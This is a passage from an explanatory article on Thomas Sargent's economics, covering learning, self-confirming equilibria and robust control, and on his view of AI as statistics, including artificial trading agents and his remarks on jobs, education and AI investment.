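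The rescue may also have led the states to expect another one. They borrowed heavily in the 1830s, and several defaulted in the early 1840s. This time Congress refused to help, and many states then wrote limits on borrowing into their constitutions. Sargent compared the European Union during the euro crisis to the early United States, because EU members kept the power to tax for themselves. The comparison shows that a bailout affects later borrowing, but not whether the gain from refusing one would justify the immediate harm in Europe.

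Sims died on 14 March 2026, aged 83. He and Sargent had been colleagues at Minnesota and were teaching a graduate course together at Princeton when the prize was announced. "I regard myself as a student of his," Sargent said in Princeton University's *Christopher Sims, revolutionary macroeconomist, Nobel laureate and generous mentor, dies at 83* (2026).

### Learning the model

The hiring firm was assumed to know that the coefficients on past sales were 0.6 and 0.3. Critics in the 1970s doubted that ordinary people knew such things, and Sargent began to study learning partly to answer them. He asked whether people who start with the wrong beliefs, and revise them as data come in, end up with rational expectations.

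In the previous section's example, the price swung between 60 and 40 dollars because the farmers always expected last year's price. Suppose they expect the average of all past prices instead. If they start by expecting 60, the first price is 40. They then expect 40, and the price is 60. In the third year they expect the average, 50, and the price is 50 from then on. The farmers have reached rational expectations without knowing anything about demand.

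Taking an average is the simplest case of least-squares learning, in which people fit a line to past data and refit it whenever new data arrive. In two papers published in 1989, Albert Marcet and Sargent worked out when this process converges, which depends on how beliefs affect outcomes. If a 1-dollar rise in the expected price raises the actual price by less than a dollar, or lowers it as in the farmers' case, errors tend to shrink.

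In a speculative market, errors in expectations can grow. Suppose the price is always twice what people expect, minus 50 dollars. An expectation of 50 dollars is correct, but people who expect 51 see a price of 52, raise their estimate, and move further from 50 every year. Learning therefore supports rational expectations in some markets and undermines it in others.

The result also depends on which variables people use to forecast. In the early studies, people had the right variables and the right form of equation, and only the numbers in it were wrong. When Marcet and Sargent withheld some useful variables, people settled on the best forecasts they could make without them. Sargent told Evans and Honkapohja that someone in that position might take a very long time to notice that better forecasts were possible.

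### Self-confirming beliefs and American inflation

In a self-confirming equilibrium, people's beliefs are right about what they often observe but may be wrong about what they rarely or never observe. In *The Conquest of American Inflation* (1999), Sargent used the idea to explain why a competent government might keep inflation high.

Suppose unemployment is 5 percent whenever people correctly foresee inflation, and each point of surprise inflation lowers it by one point. The government can't control inflation exactly, so small surprises happen every year. In its data, unemployment is therefore a point lower whenever inflation is a point higher. The government wrongly concludes that it can lower unemployment by accepting more inflation.

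Suppose also that the government wants to minimize the sum of the squares of inflation and unemployment. If people expect 5 percent inflation, the government thinks the two rates must add up to 10, so its best choice is 5 percent of each, which gives a sum of squares of 50. Inflation then matches what people expected, so nothing changes. With zero inflation, unemployment would be 5 percent once people came to expect it, and the sum of squares would be only 25. But the government believes zero inflation would mean 10 percent unemployment and a sum of squares of 100, so it never tries it and never discovers its mistake.

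The government in Sargent's model keeps re-estimating the tradeoff and gives recent years more weight. Occasionally an unusual run of disturbances makes the tradeoff look weaker, and the government lowers inflation a little. People adjust their expectations, unemployment does not stay high, and the tradeoff looks weaker still. Inflation soon falls close to zero. Over the following years, ordinary small surprises bring back the old belief, and inflation creeps up again. If this is what happened in the United States, the Fed could have brought inflation down in the 1980s without accepting the right theory.

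Sargent, Noah Williams and Tao Zha fitted a model of this kind to American data in 2006. It forecast better than advanced VARs, which surprised the committee. But Sargent and his coauthors inferred the government's beliefs from inflation and unemployment, which those beliefs were meant to explain, so records of what policymakers thought at the time would be stronger evidence. That same year, Sims and Zha found evidence that the size of the disturbances had changed but the Fed's way of responding to them had not. On that reading, the country had worse luck in the 1970s than it did later. In 2011 the committee considered the question unsettled.

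### Robust control

People who have learned a model from limited data might sensibly distrust it. From the late 1990s, Sargent and Hansen adapted robust control, an engineering method for choosing actions that do tolerably well even if one's model is somewhat wrong. In the 2005 interview, as quoted by the blog himaginary (2012), Sargent said the idea was to "give a decision maker doubts about his model".

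The decision maker imagines an opponent who makes bad outcomes more likely but pays a penalty for moving away from the trusted model:

robust value = min over q of [ Σ q·u + θ × Σ q·log(q / p) ]

Here u is the payoff from each outcome, p is its probability in the trusted model, and q is the probability the opponent chooses. The second sum, called relative entropy, measures how far q is from p. The number θ sets the penalty for that distance, so a small θ means strong distrust of the model. The opponent's best choice is to multiply each p by e^(−u/θ) and then scale the results to add up to 1.

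If a gamble pays 1 or 0 with equal probability and θ is 1, the opponent multiplies the probability of getting 1 by about 0.37 and leaves the probability of getting 0 unchanged. Once the two are rescaled to sum to 1, the feared chance of getting 0 is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. The average payoff is then 0.27, and adding the penalty of 0.11 gives a robust value of 0.38. A decision maker who trusted the model would value the gamble at 0.50 and prefer it to a certain 0.45, but the cautious one would take the 0.45.

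The gamble's value depends heavily on θ. When θ is 10, the gamble is worth 0.49 and caution hardly matters, but when θ is 0.1, it is worth only 0.07. An economist who can choose any θ can explain almost any amount of caution, and Sargent had wanted rational expectations to remove that kind of freedom.

Hansen and Sargent choose θ by asking how easily a statistician could use data to distinguish the feared model from the trusted one. After ten independent plays of this gamble, a statistician choosing between a 0.50 and a 0.73 chance of getting 0 would pick the wrong one about 22 percent of the time. After a hundred plays, the error rate would be below 1 percent. Fearing the worse odds therefore makes sense after ten plays but not after a hundred, so θ should be larger in the second case. This narrows the choice of θ considerably, but someone must still decide what error rate is high enough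 to justify the fear.

Sims raised another objection in 2001. He thought the method was useful for finding possibilities worth worrying about, but that it could not replace asking whether they are plausible. Under the method, the odds people act on depend on what they stand to lose. A farmer who needs rain will act as if drought is likely, and a neighbour who needs sunshine will act as if rain is likely, even if both have read the same forecast. These odds describe their caution well but are a poor guide to what they believe about the weather.

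### Economies with many kinds of household

The strongest recent case against rational expectations concerns models in which households differ in wealth and income. In *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, Moll (2024) considers someone taking out a mortgage in such a model. Future interest rates depend on how much everyone will save, which depends on how wealth is spread across the population. With rational expectations, the borrower therefore forecasts the whole distribution of wealth to forecast one interest rate.

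In the Bellman equation, the distribution becomes part of the situation s. If an economist sorts households into just 20 groups and lets the average wealth of each group take ten values, there are already a hundred billion billion possible situations. Economists have nicknamed the full version of the equation the "Monster equation".

Sargent's usual defence is that rational expectations describes the people inside a model and was never meant as psychology. Benjamin Moll, an economist at the London School of Economics, has a good answer. He points out that the assumption originally appealed to economists because it made models practical to solve and compare with data, but in these models it makes both impractical.

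Per Krusell and Anthony Smith offered a compromise in 1998. They showed that in a standard model of this type, households can forecast almost perfectly from average wealth alone. This weakens Moll's case for ordinary times. It helps less in a financial crisis, when it matters a great deal which households are in debt, and Moll most wants to study crises.

Moll admits he has no finished replacement. Any candidate should be practical to compute, agree with evidence about real forecasts, and let beliefs change when policy changes. The third requirement is an argument Sargent himself made in the 1970s. One of Moll's leading candidates is least-squares learning. In *Mean Field Games without Rational Expectations*, Moll and Ryzhik (2025) work out a version in which households forecast prices directly and revise their forecasts as they learn, so the distribution is no longer part of their decision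 problem.

*Equilibrium World Models*, a 2026 paper by Andreas Schaab and Simon Scheidegger, keeps rational expectations and improves how the models are solved. Economists already use neural networks to solve large models, adjusting the networks until their decisions satisfy the model's equations. The usual method checks the equations only in situations that the network's own decisions lead to in simulation. Schaab and Scheidegger compare this to a self-confirming equilibrium, because the solution can look accurate while being badly wrong about a disaster that the simulation almost never reaches.

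Their method also trains the network on rare and hypothetical situations. They take the idea from world models in AI research, which are learned representations of an environment that a system uses to predict and plan. In their method, though, the economist supplies the laws of the economy, so the network does not have to learn them. In a model of several countries with rare disasters, the usual method found no verified solution from any starting point, while theirs found one from nearly every starting point. In a model with many kinds of household, the network bases its decisions on a summary at least 25 times smaller than the full wealth distribution, and the economists check those decisions against the full distribution.

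This answers much of Moll's complaint that such models are too hard to solve. It is a much weaker answer to the complaint that real people could not make these forecasts, since a mortgage borrower has neither the network nor the equations used to train it.

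## The view that artificial intelligence is statistics

Sargent has long argued that the machine-learning methods economists now borrow from AI came largely from statistics. A remark attributed to him, supposedly from a 2018 talk in Beijing, is that artificial intelligence is "actually statistics". No first-hand record of it has surfaced. The most likely occasion is a forum of twenty Nobel laureates in the city that August, but *Nobel Laureates* (Pan, 2018), a report on the forum for the Chinese broadcaster CGTN, does not mention him.

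Sargent has said much the same elsewhere, so the quotation is not the only evidence of his view. On 30 October 2024 he told students in Shenzhen that AI is "just a function", according to SIQEF (2025), the newsletter of his institute at Peking University HSBC Business School (PHBS). At another talk there on 18 November 2025, he said that "the foundation of AI is statistics", according to PHBS's *Dialogue with a Nobel Laureate* (2025). One chooses a class of functions, such as straight lines, and then a method of fitting them to data, such as least squares.

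### From Galileo's ramp to language models

Sargent makes the case for this view at length in *Sources of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which the *Journal of Economic Dynamics and Control* published in March 2025. He describes human intelligence mainly as recognising patterns and making choices, but also includes awareness of time and space and sympathy for other people. He defines artificial intelligence as computer programs that do some of the intelligent things that people like Galileo did.

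Galileo wanted to know how fast balls of different weights fall. Aristotle had taught that heavier ones fall faster, and the clocks of the time were too crude to test this. Galileo therefore slowed the balls by rolling them down a sloping plane, and recorded how far each had travelled at various times. The distance d was proportional to the square of the time t, whatever the ball weighed.

Suppose a ball has rolled 2.1 feet after one second, 7.9 feet after two and 18.1 feet after three. To fit the function d = k·t², least squares picks the k that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible:

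k = Σ t²·d / Σ t⁴ = (1 × 2.1 + 4 × 7.9 + 9 × 18.1) / (1 + 16 + 81) ≈ 2.01

One number now summarises the table and implies that the ball will have rolled about 32 feet after four seconds, which nobody has measured. A straight line fitted to the same three points would predict about 25 feet, so the prediction depends heavily on the class of functions one starts with. Galileo did not have least squares, but Sargent thinks his experiments had all the elements of modern machine learning: collect data, look for a pattern, fit a function and apply it to new cases.

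A language model is a fitted function in the same sense. Its input is a stretch of text, its output is a probability for each word that might come next, and it has billions of parameters in place of the single k. *No Intelligence Without Statistics* (Fokoué, 2025) shows that training such a model is also a standard statistical procedure. Developers train it to reduce cross-entropy, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. If the model gave that word a 1 in 4 chance, it scores 1.39, and if it gave the word a 1 in 2 chance, it scores 0.69. Minimizing the average score makes the observed text as probable as possible, which is maximum likelihood estimation, the method Sargent and Hansen used to estimate their economic models.

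Fokoué concludes that AI is applied statistics at scale, and that computer science supplies the algorithms and hardware. This is largely right about how developers train today's models, but it leaves out some of AI. *Is there a role for statistics in artificial intelligence?* (2020) gives statistics a substantial part in the field but notes that many areas of AI use inference from symbols instead. For example, a program that checks a mathematical proof line by line does not fit anything to data.

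The largest models also work better than statistical theory predicted. In the 2024 talk, according to PHBS's transcript, Sargent said that one typically needs about 30 data points for each parameter. A model with 50 billion parameters would then need 1.5 trillion. But Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2016 that networks with more parameters than training pictures could memorise random labels, and that the same networks, which someone following textbook advice would not have used, still classified new pictures well when trained on correct labels.

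The essay is broader than the slogan, because Sargent traces AI's tools to physics, biology and economics as well as statistics. Physicists developed entropy, which many learning programs use to measure how far a model's probabilities are from the data. Hansen and Sargent use it to measure how far a feared model is from a trusted one. Biology inspired programs that cut and recombine strings of digits as if they were DNA. Economists worked out how to compute what competing players will do, and developed systems of prices and accounts that help coordinate many separate decisions.

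AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat world champions at the board game Go, combines several of these. It uses dynamic programming, random simulation and a search through possible moves. Sargent compares its design to cooking, where one adds an ingredient, tastes the result and then adds something else.

The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that evolution left people with poor intuitions about some subjects that modern life depends on. People misjudge very rare risks, for instance, and tend to resent middlemen. Sargent lists these subjects as physics, biology, statistics and economics, and he finds it paradoxical that the same four supplied AI's tools. He considers this a good reason to study them.

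### Artificial agents that learned to use money

Sargent has also built artificial agents. In the spring of 1987, at the Santa Fe Institute, he met the computer scientist John Holland, who had designed programs that learn by making rules compete. Sargent was then studying how people might learn to have rational expectations, and he could use Holland's programs to simulate people who start out knowing almost nothing.

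In *Money as a Medium of Exchange in an Economy with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (1990), Marimon, McGrattan and Sargent put such programs into a model economy designed by Nobuhiro Kiyotaki and Randall Wright. Suppose farmers grow wheat and want cloth, weavers make cloth and want salt, and salt-makers want wheat. They meet in random pairs. No single swap can give both people what they want, so they can trade only if one of them accepts a good they have no use for. If farmers accept salt for their wheat and later exchange it for cloth, they are using salt as money.

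Each agent has a set of if-then rules, such as "if I hold wheat and someone offers salt, accept". Rules that apply to the same situation bid points for the right to act, and the winner gives the points it bid to the rule that acted before it. Suppose the rule "if I hold salt and someone offers cloth, accept" has 100 points and bids a tenth of them. It earns a reward when the farmer gets the cloth, and it gives 10 points to the rule that accepted the salt. Accepting salt is therefore rewarded, even though salt is useless to a farmer. These transfers work roughly like the Bellman equation, passing the value of a later situation back to the choice that led to it. The program also occasionally creates new rules by recombining successful ones and changing a few digits at random.

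The paper simulates eight economies. The agents, which are learning programs, learned to use certain goods as money without being told to, and in one economy they learned to accept a token with no use of its own. In one case they settled on a stable pattern of trade that the economists had not anticipated and could only verify afterwards.

Later programs learned in situations where simpler methods fail. The agents in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Monetary Model* (2021) use neural networks and learn by trial and reward. Their economy has a central bank and a treasury, each of which can be active (pursuing its own aims) or passive (adjusting to the other). When exactly one is active, both these agents and older adaptive learners reach rational expectations. When both are active or both are passive, only the neural-network agents find an equilibrium, because the older learners rely on a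 linear approximation of the economy. An economy can therefore end up in more states than earlier work on learning suggested.

In 2026 Sargent and Ziyue Yang returned to the 1990 questions using a version of MuZero that stores what it learns in tables. MuZero, a descendant of AlphaGo, learns its own model of the environment and plans with it. Sargent and Yang ask whether the agents come to use money, and whether they reach rational expectations or only a self-confirming equilibrium, in which they may stay wrong about things they rarely see.

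Sargent described this work in a keynote at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July. According to NTU Singapore's *Rational Expectations, World Models, and the Future of AI* (2026), he said the work had taught the two of them about the limits and potential of building world models. He said an AI world model is a set of learned probabilities that a system uses to predict, plan and control. He called a rational expectations equilibrium a shared world model because everyone in it uses the same correct probabilities.

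The rules of Go stay the same whatever the players believe, but prices depend on what buyers and sellers expect. If millions of people used the same AI system to forecast house prices, its forecasts would change the prices. That effect alone could make the forecasts wrong if the system was trained on data from before its release.

In November 2025, a student asked Sargent how AI would affect rational expectations. He thought that if AI simply helped people process information, they might forecast better, which would bring them closer to the theory. If AI agents started to invent new strategies and respond to one another, economists would have to model those agents and how they learn. By June 2026 he was more sceptical. When asked whether the theory would fully apply once everybody had an AI agent to make their decisions, he replied, "Not going to happen soon", according to Peking University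 HSBC Business School. He said that even the best algorithms perform poorly in very simple model economies because there is too much to learn.

### Jobs, teaching and the bet on scale

Sargent has been fairly optimistic about AI's effect on jobs. In July 2024 he said that AI and software are just tools and would create new businesses (Zhong, 2024, *AI, free trade seen as boon for world*). He was less sure about timing, saying that "no one knows" how quickly AI will affect the economy (Wu, 2024, *Nobel Laureate Thomas Sargent Expects AI to Create New Jobs*).

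He also doubted that AI would take programmers' jobs. In *A Positivist in Artificial Intelligence Era* (2024), an interview with PKU Financial Review, he said ChatGPT mostly repeated or replaced things people could already do. He was more excited about similar methods in biology. That October he said language models could speed up a good programmer, who still had to catch the models' subtle mistakes. The technology has advanced a lot since then, so these remarks are a poor guide to programmers' jobs now.

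Sargent's view of AI in education is much more negative. In June 2026 he said it had been "very harmful" when he was teaching in the United States, where teachers almost had to give oral exams to prevent cheating. He said more and more people decide they don't need to learn things because AI does them well, while the few who learn the basics first and then use AI become "fairly powerful". He calls AI a complement for these people because it makes their own skill worth more. His account is based on teaching experience, not a controlled study, but it explains how AI can help some students and harm others.

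Sargent expressed his strongest doubts about AI in the November 2025 talk. A student asked about a claim by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, that language models have no model of the world and can't learn from experience. Sargent answered that American companies were betting trillions of dollars, much of it borrowed, that bigger models would jump to general intelligence, but that the companies couldn't really explain why this would happen. He said the models still mainly recognized patterns and drew analogies. He cited Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who thinks that language models rest on a mistaken idea of intelligence and lack kinds of understanding that even a cat has. The spending reminded Sargent of the dot-com bubble of 1999–2000, and he said that most of the companies will fail if LeCun is right.

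There was already evidence against part of this view. In *AI at the Technology Frontier*, a sympathetic discussion of Sargent's essay, Levey points out that several AI models had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July. Olympiad problems are new each year and require full proofs. If solving them is pattern recognition and analogy, then so is much of human mathematics.

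Either Sargent's description of the models was therefore too narrow, or fitting it did not limit them much. His claim that scale alone would not be enough is harder to judge, because developers built bigger models but also trained them by trial and reward and let them work through a problem at length before answering. LeCun may still be right that another design would learn from far less experience, as a cat does. Most of economics also has no equivalent of a proof checker, and nobody can be certain that a new policy rule will work until a government tries it.

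The comparison to a bubble is a separate question, since the internet did well after the dot-com crash while many of its early investors did not. The cost of a given level of AI performance has also fallen quickly, which is good for users but means that an expensive lead can soon lose its value. AI companies could fail to earn back what they borrowed even if their models work as promised.

### Does "statistical" mean limited, or safe?

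Calling AI "just statistics" does not show that its abilities are limited, or that an AI with limited abilities can't be dangerous, though people who call it that sometimes draw both conclusions.

AI's abilities would be limited only if no function fitted to data could do what human thought does. Sargent's own example suggests otherwise, because Galileo's fitted function captured a law of nature that later helped Newton. Galileo also worked before probability theory existed. If his method counts as statistics, then most of science does too, and being statistical is not much of a limit. In the November talk, Sargent said that he answers questions by listening, grouping similar ones together and forming a response, and that AI also does this inside a machine.

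Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, said in 2025 that "these things do understand". Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, quoted this to central bankers at the Jackson Hole meeting in August. Hinton and Sargent can both be right, because "statistics" describes how developers find the function, while whether the function understands anything depends on what it does.

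Sargent made a more specific argument for a limit to AI in a December 2025 lecture. PHBS's *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) reports him saying that AI was good at describing patterns but that explaining them remained a significant challenge. Wuhan University's *Professor Thomas Sargent Discusses the Prospects and Challenges of Machine Learning* reports that he used Kepler and Newton to distinguish descriptive models from structural ones. Kepler found the pattern in the planets' movements, and Newton found the forces behind it. Sargent has long made the same point about economics, where an equation fitted to past hiring fails when policy changes.

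This limit applies to a function fitted only to past hiring, but it may not apply to a language model, which has also learned from economics textbooks and can write down and solve a structural model. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that technical progress may overtake any defence of statistics based on what machines can't do. It instead defends statistics by appealing to the conditions that make a conclusion justified, which stay the same whoever does the analysis. Sargent's 1976 proof that rival theories can fit the same data equally well also holds whoever does the analysis. An AI with only those data could not tell the theories apart, however capable it was.

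The view that AI is statistics would imply that AI is safe only if serious harm required broad, humanlike intelligence. The government in Sargent's model of American inflation is a counterexample. It only fits a line to its data, yet it keeps inflation needlessly high because it has power and never tries the policy that would reveal its mistake. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) considers how, in the coming decade, AI agents may carry out long and complex tasks across the economy with little direct human oversight. Such agents could make the same kind of mistake whether or not they understand anything. More capable agents might notice the mistake sooner, but they could also do more damage before then.

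Sargent has not argued that AI is safe because it is statistical. No public statement by him on whether AI could cause a catastrophe has come to light, so he cannot be counted among those who fear one or those who dismiss the idea. The closest he has come is a conversation with students at the school's UK campus in May 2026, where he worried that people could become too dependent on AI in everyday life and find it difficult to stop, according to PHBS's *Beyond the Lecture* (2026). They also discussed whether regulation was feasible and the dilemma it poses for leaders.
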